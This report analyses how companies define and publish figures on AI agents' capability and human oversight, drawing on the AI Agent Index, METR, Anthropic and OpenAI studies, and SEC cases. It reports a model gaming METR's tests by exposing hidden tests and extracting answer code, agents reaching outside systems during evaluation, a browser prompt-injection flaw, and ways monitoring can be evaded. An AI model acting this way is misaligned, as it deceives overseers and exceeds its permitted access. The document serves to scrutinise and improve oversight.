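# Self-reported disclosure about AI agents: how to define, publish and check figures on capability and human oversight

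## What agent disclosures contain and who relies on them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Companies that build or run agents publish documents describing what the agents can do, which tests they were given and how often a person looks at their work. For most of the numbers in these documents, the company itself chose what to count, kept the records and did the calculations.

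This report takes its definition of an agent from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real usage by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The definition is broad, and there is no agreed one. Usually one organisation, the developer, builds the model or the agent, and another, the deployer, uses the agent under its own authority. The phrase "under its own authority" comes from *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which defines the Act's terms. The Act gives each role its own duties. It uses the term "provider" instead of "developer", and this is slightly broader because it also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. An AI laboratory that uses its own agents for its own research is both developer and deployer.

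A figure is self-reported when the organisation it describes controls the definition, the data and the calculation. For example, suppose a retailer buys a customer-service agent from a developer, which makes the retailer the deployer. The agent handles 100,000 customer cases a month and can pay refunds. If the retailer announces that its staff review a certain share of those refunds, that figure is self-reported, because the retailer decided what counts as a review, took the count from its own logs and had its own analyst calculate the share. The figure may be accurate, but an outsider can't tell from the figure alone.

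### The kinds of document

A system card is a document published with a model or agent that describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that operates a web browser and a terminal for its user, is a fairly full example. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents, reports that OpenAI's tests covered usage-policy compliance, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations, fairness, weapons-related risks, cyber capabilities and autonomy. Such a card mostly describes the agent as it was at release.

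What happens afterwards goes in a periodic report, which covers a stated period and uses the same headings each time so that readers can compare one quarter with the last. Many companies instead publish a metric, which is one or a few numbers with as much or as little explanation of the method as the company likes. Anthropic explained its method at length when it published figures on Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran it on full auto-approve (a setting that lets an agent act without asking a person to confirm each action) about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic also published the weaknesses of its data, including one that applies to almost any developer's figures.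 An agent that seems to run alone when seen from Anthropic's servers may have human review later, inside the customer's own systems, where Anthropic can't observe it.

An incident report covers a single event in which an agent acted outside its authorised scope or caused harm, and the report has to include its definition of an incident. Companies have less control over this kind of disclosure because someone else often publicises the incident first. Security researchers or affected parties had already made public every incident that Staufer and colleagues recorded.

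### Why the model's documents do not cover the agent

Most agents run on a model that another company trained. That model often has a long system card of its own, but citing the card is not enough to disclose how the agent is set up. The card from the invented retailer's supplier would contain nothing about the largest refund the agent can pay, which customer records it can open, or whether a clerk sees a payment before it goes out. These are the retailer's settings, and the people who tested the model never saw them.

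*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews the software that developers build around language models, called the harness, and treats autonomy as a "configurable parameter of the harness". An operator can make the agent wait for approval before every consequential action, let it act and inspect the result before anything becomes final, or let it run freely and halt only on a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step. These choices can differ by task, tool and company policy, so two businesses can start from the same model and end up with agents that carry quite different risks.

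The autonomy of an agent built with HubSpot's Breeze, a product businesses use to create their own workflow agents, depends heavily on its settings. Staufer and colleagues rated Breeze on the five-level scale from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which runs from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can set an agent to start when a record changes and run in the background without approval, which is L5. Customers choose these settings without being able to inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every way they will use the product.

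Tools such as a browser or connected accounts expose an agent to attacks that a model without them doesn't face. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, the browser agent of the search company Perplexity, could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, and that specially built web addresses could pull data out of services the user had connected. Memory also creates risk, because an agent that keeps notes between cases can carry a wrong detail from one customer's case into the next.

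Documents most easily go wrong in describing the people around the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when an agent's stated autonomy depends on human approval and the approvals are pro forma, its real autonomy is higher than stated. If a clerk at the invented retailer clicks "approve" on every refund without reading it, the agent is deciding the refunds, regardless of the retailer's written policy.

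There is still a case for relying on model-level documents, because some facts about a model apply to everything built on it. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and Staufer and colleagues grant that this concentration could simplify evaluation, since testers can focus on a few models. But facts about a model don't establish how an agent built on it will behave with a given set of tools and degree of freedom, and neither do benchmark scores. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, separates capability (how well an agent performs on benchmarks) from autonomy (how far it acts without its user), but notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks anyway.

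The developer and the deployer should probably both write the agent's disclosure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the developer responsible for building the oversight interfaces and the mechanisms that make an agent pause for a person, and the deployer responsible for choosing which forms of oversight apply to its own operation. The developer can state which controls exist, but only the deployer knows which ones it has switched on and what its staff do with them.

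### What each reader has to decide

To decide whether to delegate a task, a user needs to know what the agent can access, which actions it will ask about first, and how to stop it. Agents that look alike differ a good deal on these points. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at steps such as a checkout, while Comet, once started, gives the user little chance to step in before it finishes. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, and found none for four that run autonomously. They also warn that in chat products, a request typed into the same text box can lead to a harmless answer or an action on a live website, and users may not know in advance which one they will get.

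A business customer has to decide whether to buy an agent, and buying one often means taking on part of the safety work. Platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules and leave the customer to set them up. The buyer therefore needs a list of what it must configure, a way to monitor individual runs (for many business agents, the public documents leave it unclear whether one exists), and evidence it can weigh. HubSpot reports that an outside firm, PacketLabs, did penetration testing on Breeze (tried to break in), but it gives no method or results, so a buyer learns little more than that a test took place.

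A regulator must decide whether to act, either by questioning one company or by writing a rule for all of them. To do so, it needs figures that mean the same thing across companies, and a company that is accountable for them. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents that cover only the model can give regulators and buyers false assurance, because responsibility is spread across the model, the agent and its deployment, and no single company clearly bears it.

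These readers can use the same number differently. Suppose the invented retailer's agent mishandles one case in a thousand. A shopper with a refund claim will probably find that good enough. Another shop considering buying the same agent will want to know which settings produced that rate, since its own settings may differ. A consumer authority will want to know how many customers are affected. At 100,000 cases a month, that is 100 customers a month and 1,200 a year, and the authority will ask how much money they lost and whether they got it back.

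### What companies publish: the 2025 AI Agent Index

The Index is the best evidence on how much of this companies publish. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, found by running search queries through language models, and screened them against three sets of criteria as of 31 December 2025. First, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broadly stated goal, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with new tasks. Second, it had to have heavy search interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry groups and safety commitments. Third, it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without engineering skills. Thirty agents passed: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

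The team filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents (1,350 in all), using documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents. They ran no tests on the agents. Seven authors annotated the fields, each covering one group of fields across all 30 agents so that the same person's standard applied to every agent. A second author checked every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that the item did not exist.

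Four of the 30 agents have their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper gives the number as two, apparently by mistake, since the findings name all four.) Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there is no information on third-party testing for 23. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents at frontier levels of autonomy, of which only the four with system cards have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

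Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Across 30 agents, these fields make 240 entries, and the team found no public information for 135 of them. Claude Code had public information in all eight fields, while the agents of Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one.

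Staufer and colleagues describe the pattern as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general frameworks and hold back the evidence. They partly rely on a comparison between the nine agents with capability benchmarks and the five with internal safety results, but both numbers are too low to be strong evidence. The Index's empty entries are better evidence that companies describe safety testing less readily than other aspects of their agents. Of the 227 empty entries, 92 are outside the safety fields, where they make up about 8% of 1,110 entries. Within the safety fields, 56% of entries are empty.

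Some of the counts have changed since the first release. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the University of Cambridge's press release of February 2026, gives 198 empty entries and five agents with known incidents or security concerns, while the current version has 227 and eight. In the press release, browser agents are missing the most safety information, narrowly ahead of business agents. In the revised figures, business agents are missing more (66%, against 60% for browser agents). The counts of four, 25 and 23 did not change, but anyone who quotes the others should name the version.

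The companies behind the models don't do much better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on how much they disclose about their flagship models, and the average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The 2025 edition used rewritten criteria and a different set of companies, so the size of the fall is doubtful, although some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before.

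An empty entry in the Agent Index means that the team found nothing in public. The company may have run careful tests and, for any of several reasons, not published the results. The team may also have missed some documents, because it read only those in English and Mandarin. A filled entry shows that a company published a claim but does not establish that the claim is true. The developers could have resolved much of this uncertainty, but when Staufer and colleagues gave them four weeks to correct their entries, 23% replied in some form and only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments.

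The selection rules also leave out many agents. The Index excludes products that a company uses only internally and agents built for a single line of work. The invented retailer's agent, which only does customer service, would not have qualified.

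## Stating what an agent can do

Companies usually state what an agent can do as a single number, such as "resolves 80% of customer cases". That number depends on which tasks the company counts, what it counts as success, who grades the results, how reliable the agent must be and how much human help it may have. A company can therefore make the choices that give the most flattering number without misreporting any cases.

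### What "80% resolved" can mean

Suppose the invented retailer announces that its customer-service agent resolves 80% of cases. The agent closes 80,000 of 100,000 cases in a month without staff, so the percentage is calculated correctly. But the agent decides when to close a case, so the 80,000 may include customers who received the wrong refund, got an answer to a question they didn't ask, or gave up.

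To check, the retailer draws 1,000 closed cases at random and follows each one for 30 days, because many mistakes only show up later, when a refund fails to arrive or the customer writes in again about the same order. Reviewers then find that the agent handled 850 of the 1,000 cases (85%) correctly.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 83% to 87%. The agent closed 80% of all cases, so the share it both closed and handled correctly is 0.80 × 85%, or 68% (66% to 70%).

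| Figure for the invented retailer | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | cases the agent closed without staff | all 100,000 cases |
| 85% (83 to 87) | cases the agent handled correctly | the cases it closed |
| 68% (66 to 70) | cases the agent closed and handled correctly | all 100,000 cases |

All three figures are true of the same month. The 80% is useful to a manager planning how many clerks to employ, and the 85% to a customer wondering whether to trust the answer they just got. Most people who read "resolves 80% of cases" will probably take it to mean what the 68% measures. The gap between 80% and 68% is about 12,000 cases a month that the agent closed and got wrong. (The one-in-a-thousand error rate in the earlier example was a separate supposition.)

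The retailer could fairly object that every case the agent passed to staff counts as a failure in the 68%. If company policy reserves large refunds for staff, the agent is right to hand them over. The retailer could reasonably exclude such cases if it fixed the list of exclusions before the month began. If it draws up the list afterwards, it can exclude whatever was hard for the agent. The 85% has the opposite weakness, because an agent can raise it by passing on anything difficult and closing only the easy cases.

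The mix of tasks also affects the rate. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. If the invented retailer's customers mostly ask where their parcels are in December and mostly dispute refunds in January, the resolution rate will probably drop in January even though nobody has changed the agent. Publishing the rate for each type of case next to the overall rate would let a reader see this.

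The interval of 83% to 87% accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes or for wronged customers who never complained and whose cases therefore look fine. A biased sample would be worse still. If the retailer had followed up only the customers who answered a satisfaction survey, a larger sample would have given a narrower interval around the wrong number.

### Tasks completed by cheating

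The definition of success can change a result more than twentyfold, even on a fixed set of test tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June 2026. METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is easy to mistake for how long the model can keep running.

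METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same set of attempts, changing only how it treated those in which the model cheated. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When cheating counted as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the top of which is more than five years of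 full-time work.

Throwing out the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Marking them as failures may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. This is still the most sensible of the three methods for someone deciding whether to delegate work, because a user who asked for a working program and got code that only tricks the tests hasn't got what they asked for. METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and partly on the long-term trend.

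METR is a third party, but OpenAI, the developer, provided access and had to approve the post before publication. A developer running the same tests alone could have published any of the three numbers, and a reader who saw only "71 hours" would have had no reason to suspect the other two. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a full statement of the result would need to include that wording.

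Something similar could happen at the invented retailer. If the agent's instructions reward it for closing cases, it might close the awkward ones by paying refunds that company policy doesn't allow. Those customers would be satisfied and wouldn't write in again, so a reviewer who checked only whether they came back within 30 days would mark the cases as correct. Reviewers also need to compare each refund with the policy.

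### Grading by AI models

The invented retailer could pay people to read 1,000 cases. Large AI developers produce far more agent work than their staff could read, and some now use AI models to grade it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how its researchers use coding agents, reports that agents' success rates on research tasks generally rose between January and July 2026. OpenAI measured success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts the tasks by outcome. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a human would take.

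OpenAI limited this analysis to tasks with a "ground truth outcome", meaning independent evidence of how the task turned out, and excluded those it couldn't classify with certainty. This is a defensible way to avoid guessing, but it leaves the tasks that are easy to verify. Whether code runs is easier to establish than whether an experiment was worth doing, so the results probably reflect engineering more than research judgement. The text of the post doesn't give the share of tasks excluded, and the success rates appear only in the charts.

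The trend in success rates is also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI reports that researchers have been handing over higher-level and longer tasks. If they also learned which requests the agents handle well, that would raise success rates in addition to the agents' own improvement. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

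In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index that uses the company's own models to estimate how much of its AI research and development is now done by AI. News coverage focused on the result that Claude "leads" 26% of that work. The paper also gave figures on how the company monitors its agents.

"Leads" has a technical meaning here. Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main levels:

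- AL0: AI has no part in the work.
- AL3: AI collaborates, and can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4 ("leads"): a person gives a high-level instruction and then supervises, and AI can do most of a task by itself.
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously, from finding the problem to deploying the solution.

Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, including that 26%, so roughly two-thirds, or a little more, was at AL3. An AI system can reach AL4 without choosing any research questions, although leading research ordinarily means choosing them.

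IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the work in these categories, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

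This is a serious attempt to cover all the work, including the parts that produce no code, and it is more informative than a count of lines written or hours run. OpenAI, for example, reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. That figure measures only running time, and an agent can run for a long time and achieve nothing, so it does not show that agents do three-quarters of the research.

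But Anthropic's index depends on Claude's judgement at two stages, and both start from written records. If a researcher thought through a problem on a walk and then typed one line to the agent, the record would make it seem that the agent did nearly everything. A grader from the same model family as the agent may also accept mistakes that it would have made itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method.

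The grader's accuracy is especially important because the scale has steps. A category of work that moves just over the line between AL3 and AL4 counts in full towards the 26%. If much of the work was already close to that line in February, a modest improvement in the agents could have produced most of the rise, and so could a slightly more generous reading of "most of a task". The increase is too large to dismiss as grading noise without evidence, but it does not show that Claude became 26 times more capable in six months. The percentage also depends on whether work is counted by task, by hours or by importance, so anyone comparing the index with another laboratory's should check the weights first.

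Developers can test a model used as a grader. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model classify the sessions, then checked its labels against data the software recorded automatically. When no such data exist, people can grade a random subset without seeing the model's answers, and the company can publish how often their grades matched the model's. For the 26%, the most useful subset would be tasks near the line between AL3 and AL4. Outsiders who are given internal access can also examine the underlying evidence, as METR did for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

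### How reliable the agent must be

A 50% success rate is a sensible threshold for comparing models because the task length at which a model fails as often as it succeeds is relatively easy to find. However, few businesses would accept that rate from an agent that pays refunds. A time horizon means very little without its threshold, because success falls as tasks get longer, so a stricter threshold gives a shorter horizon for the same model.

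Even with 85% accuracy, the chance of a mistake grows as an agent handles more cases. If each case the invented retailer's agent closes has an 85% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that ten are all correct is 0.85^10, or about 20%. A business customer that has ten cases closed by the agent will therefore probably get at least one mistake.

Real failures are seldom independent. The agent might handle nearly all ordinary returns correctly but get nearly all returns of orders shipped in two parcels wrong. The average would still be 85%, but most of the failures would affect customers with split orders. Mistakes also differ in severity, since a wrong answer about opening hours wastes a few minutes while a refund to the wrong account may be hard to recover. Rates for particular kinds of task and a description of the worst errors are therefore more useful than a more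 precise average to a reader deciding what to delegate.

Some claims have no threshold. OpenAI announced in the same September post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research work "under human direction", even when the same work would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. This definition fits an agent that succeeds three times in ten as well as one that succeeds nine times in ten. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on its own measurements, but because the definition doesn't require a success rate, an outsider cannot show that the conclusion is wrong.

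### Human help

"Under human direction" doesn't specify how much direction. OpenAI reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

This gives an upper limit on what the agents did unaided. Even if every 4-to-8-hour task in the analysis had succeeded, agents would have finished fewer than half without an intervention. If the true success rate was lower, so was the unaided share. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a number that makes its agents look less independent, and for adding that they still need "significant human steering". But the post doesn't define an intervention. Answering a quick question about file names could count as one, and so could spotting that the agent is running the wrong experiment, which is a much larger contribution. The post also gives this figure only for tasks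 of 4 to 8 hours, although the definition of a research intern includes tasks of several days.

A company can also leave human help out of its figures. Presto Automation, a US restaurant-technology company, sold Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. In filings and investor presentations, the company reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It also claimed in five registration statements that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking".

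The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, investigated and issued an order in January 2025. According to the order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the published rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version of Presto's own technology, software transcribed the customer's speech for workers at other sites, including in the Philippines and India. Those workers entered every order, because the system could not process one without them. In a more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

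The rates at the largest customer came from another company's technology, which Presto had installed under its own brand. The SEC found those rates misleading because Presto hadn't disclosed whose technology had achieved them. Presto also hadn't independently verified the supplier's data.

Presto's executives knew the terms were a problem. In October 2022, one warned colleagues against talking to customers about an automation rate, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that investors were hearing about accuracy above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected the record only between October and December 2023, after learning of the investigation. It then disclosed that, even counting only interventions by restaurant staff, the average non-intervention rate for its own technology was 85%, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%.

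The SEC's findings come from a settlement, so no court tested them, and Presto neither admitted nor denied them (except as to the SEC's jurisdiction). The SEC ordered Presto to cease and desist from further violations but imposed no fine, after considering the company's financial condition. One of the provisions it applied, Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, requires only negligence, so a company can violate it with a misleading figure even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. The SEC also found that Presto had made nobody formally responsible for ensuring that its filings were accurate.

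The account of Nate, an app that promised to buy things from online shops for its users, comes from charging documents, so it consists of allegations that have not been proven. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil complaint. The prosecutors alleged that Saniger raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed the purchases, with people stepping in only for unusual cases. They alleged that workers overseas completed the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was effectively 0%.

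If the allegations are right, the two cases need different remedies. Presto's rates measured something real but had a misleading name, and one added sentence about the off-site workers would have changed how investors understood the rates. Nate would have had almost no automation to measure, and only someone with access to the transaction records could have found that out.

The invented retailer's phrase "without staff" needs an equally careful definition. "Staff" should include contractors, outsourced call centre workers and anyone at the supplier who steps in, as well as the retailer's own clerks. Correcting the agent's mistakes should also count as staff involvement. If clerks quietly correct wrong refunds during the 30 days before the reviewers look, some of the 850 correct cases are partly the clerks' work, and the agent on its own got fewer than 85% right.

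## Defining how much of an agent's activity is overseen

A coverage ratio is the share of an agent's activity that passes through a stated form of oversight:

coverage ratio = activity overseen ÷ all activity

Suppose the invented retailer's customer-service agent takes 500,000 actions a month. Of these, 490,000 are lookups (such as finding an order) and messages to customers, and software scans all of them. The other 10,000 are refunds. A clerk approves each of the 2,000 large refunds before the money goes out, but neither a person nor software checks the 8,000 small ones. By counting both the scanned and the approved actions, the retailer can announce that it oversees 98.4% of its agent's actions (492,000 of 500,000).

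The calculation is correct, but the missing 1.6% is all payments. If only oversight by people counts, coverage is 2,000 out of 500,000, or 0.4%. Both percentages describe the same month, and a reader given only one couldn't work out the other.

### What to state with the ratio

An organisation that publishes a coverage ratio also needs to state the unit it counts, which agents are in the denominator, who or what oversees them, whether the oversight happens before or after the agent acts, and how thorough the check is.

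Coverage can be measured by action, by session (one continuous stretch of work by the agent) or by case. The invented retailer has 100,000 cases a month, with an average of five actions each. Suppose that no case has more than one refund and every case includes at least one lookup or message. Software then checks part of every case, so the retailer could claim 100% coverage of cases. If it counted only cases in which every action was checked, coverage would fall to 92%, because the 8,000 cases with small refunds would be excluded. A person is involved in 2% of cases, which sounds better than 0.4% of actions. Counting actions also allows coverage to rise without any improvement in oversight. If an update made the agent do twice as many lookups and send twice as many messages, coverage would rise from 98.4% to 99.2%, but the same 8,000 refunds would still go unchecked.

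Organisations can also shrink the denominator by leaving out pilots, agents that contractors run, or agents in tests. Leaving out tests is a serious omission for AI developers. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of AI incidents, describes agents that reached other organisations' real systems during training or evaluation between May and September 2026. A ratio that covered only agents in everyday use would have excluded those agents.

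The overseer may be a person or an automated monitor. An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that inspects an agent's actions before they take effect (online) or afterwards (offline). Software can inspect hundreds of thousands of actions cheaply, while a clerk can phone the customer or ask the warehouse whether the parcel came back. The invented retailer's 98.4% figure combines both kinds of oversight, although software performs more than 99% of the oversight counted.

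The timing of a check matters most for actions that are hard to undo. A clerk who checks a refund before it is paid can stop it, but a week later would have to ask the customer for the money back. Later checks are still useful for work that staff can easily correct, and for finding mistakes that only become visible over many cases. Because "after" could mean a few minutes later or at the end of the quarter, the organisation should also publish the usual delay between the action and the check.

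Depth is the hardest of the five to quantify. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that one company may use "human review" for a quick glance and another for a detailed audit. Automated checks vary in the same way. If the invented retailer's scan only searches for card numbers and abusive language, it will miss a polite message that misstates the returns policy, yet the message still counts as overseen. Lemieux and Abouzeid draw on a theory of crime prevention in which a guardian has to be capable as well as present. A coverage ratio measures only presence, so the organisation has to test capability separately by checking how many mistakes the overseer catches.

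### Coverage by stakes

An overall ratio mostly reflects the agent's most frequent actions, which are usually its least consequential. The invented retailer's large refunds average 300 euros and its small ones 50, so each month the agent refunds 600,000 euros with a clerk's approval and 400,000 euros without it.

| Coverage at the invented retailer | Overseen | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4% of actions | 492,000 actions | 500,000 actions |
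| 0.4% of actions, if only people count | 2,000 actions | 500,000 actions |
| 20% of refunds | 2,000 refunds | 10,000 refunds |
| 60% of refunded money | 600,000 euros | 1,000,000 euros |

The 20% and 60% figures differ because the retailer sensibly has clerks look at the largest payments. If it could publish only one of the four figures, the 60% would probably be the most useful to an investor. A customer with a 50-euro claim would learn more from being told that nobody checks refunds of that size.

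A fixed limit also gives people a reason to stay below it. A fraudster who learns that small refunds go out unchecked can ask for many of them, and an agent that pays 300 euros in six instalments of 50 would avoid the clerk even if nobody intended it to. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* quotes Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, as saying that current monitoring tends to miss, among other things, slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to set off an alarm. The retailer should therefore publish the total paid out in unchecked refunds as well as the percentage.

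Stakes can also be ranked by whether an action can be undone, not just by the money involved. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic gave an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. By that standard, many of the invented retailer's supposedly routine actions are irreversible, since it can't unsend a message promising a refund that its policy doesn't allow. The retailer should decide which actions count as high-stakes before it calculates the ratio, or it may be tempted to classify actions as low-stakes because they have no oversight.

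A clerk's time is sometimes better spent on something other than raising coverage. Suppose the retailer had a clerk check 400 of the 8,000 small refunds, picked at random. Coverage of refunds would rise only from 20% to 24%. But if 3% of small refunds were wrong, the clerk would expect to find about 12 errors, and the retailer would have its first reasonable estimate of the errors in small refunds, which it had never checked. Rechecking 400 large refunds would add little by comparison.

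### A million tool calls

In part of the February study, Anthropic estimated how often people are involved in the work of its customers' agents. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers' own software uses Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending an email. Claude then classified each call using the conversation so far and the customer's standing instructions to the agent.

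About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic's researchers checked a set of Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A conversation can include the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, for example when an agent moderates comments posted by the public. The figures on human involvement are therefore upper bounds. If one in ten of the "human involved" labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66% instead of 73%. Anthropic also calls the 80% an upper bound on direct human oversight, but the 73% is more relevant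 because the 80% includes agents with only restricted permissions.

These figures are upper bounds on the human involvement visible in the data, so they may overstate it. Anthropic can't see inside customers' own systems, and any review there would raise the true figure. Nobody outside the customers' companies can say which error is larger.

Few of the actions are irreversible, but the published figures don't show how many of those had human involvement. In a sample of about one million calls, the 0.8% that are irreversible come to about 8,000, and the 27% with no apparent human involvement come to about 270,000. All 8,000 could be among the 270,000 without changing any of the three headline percentages. Publishing the rate of human involvement for the irreversible calls alone would settle this.

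Anthropic partly did this by having Claude score calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaging the scores over groups of similar actions. Only a few groups scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. These averages can hide a dangerous call in a harmless group, and Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers. It also couldn't separate real work from tests, and many of the riskiest groups looked like security evaluations.

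#### Why involvement falls on complex tasks

Humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Most people would want more human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones, since complex tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong.

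Anthropic suggests two reasons why complex tasks may get less human oversight. First, a person can approve each step of a three-step task but is unlikely to do so for one with 500. Second, complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. The second explanation relies on data from Claude Code sessions, because Anthropic can't tell how experienced its API customers are. The first seems stronger, since it would hold even if every customer were equally careful.

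Like the invented retailer's resolution rate, the overall 73% depends on the mix of tasks, so it would fall if customers moved from simple tasks to complex ones. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, an agent that edits files hundreds of times in a row counts for far more than one that finishes its job in three calls. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the 73% is a poor guide to customer-service agents such as the retailer's.

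Anthropic argues that oversight depends on people being in a position to monitor an agent and step in, and it opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. This standard is reasonable for a programmer who watches an agent work and can stop it. But it makes coverage harder to count, because someone who could step in may be looking at something else. An organisation that counts sessions as overseen because someone could have stepped in should report them separately from actions that somebody approved.

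### Monitoring inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three metrics for the oversight of a laboratory's own agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, lists them as coverage, latency and escalation rate. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains them, in the same order, as how much agent activity the company monitors, how long a review takes, and how often monitoring flags an agent's behaviour.

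Anthropic also published its own figures for August, when about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint gives the main numbers, starting with everything the agents did and narrowing to the few cases that people saw.

| Stage | Amount | Who or what looks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online monitor | all actions on the platform | software | before the action |
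| Blocked by the online monitor | about 1 in 47,000 decisions | software | before the action |
| Flagged by the offline monitor | about 100,000 transcripts a week | software, then more automated review | after the action |
| Passed to people | about 50 cases a week | people | after the action |

The 100% in the top row means that, by Anthropic's account, software inspected every agent action on this platform before it happened, usually within seconds. This is a strong claim, because a monitor that checks every action beforehand can stop a harmful one, and an agent can't avoid inspection by being one of 30,000.

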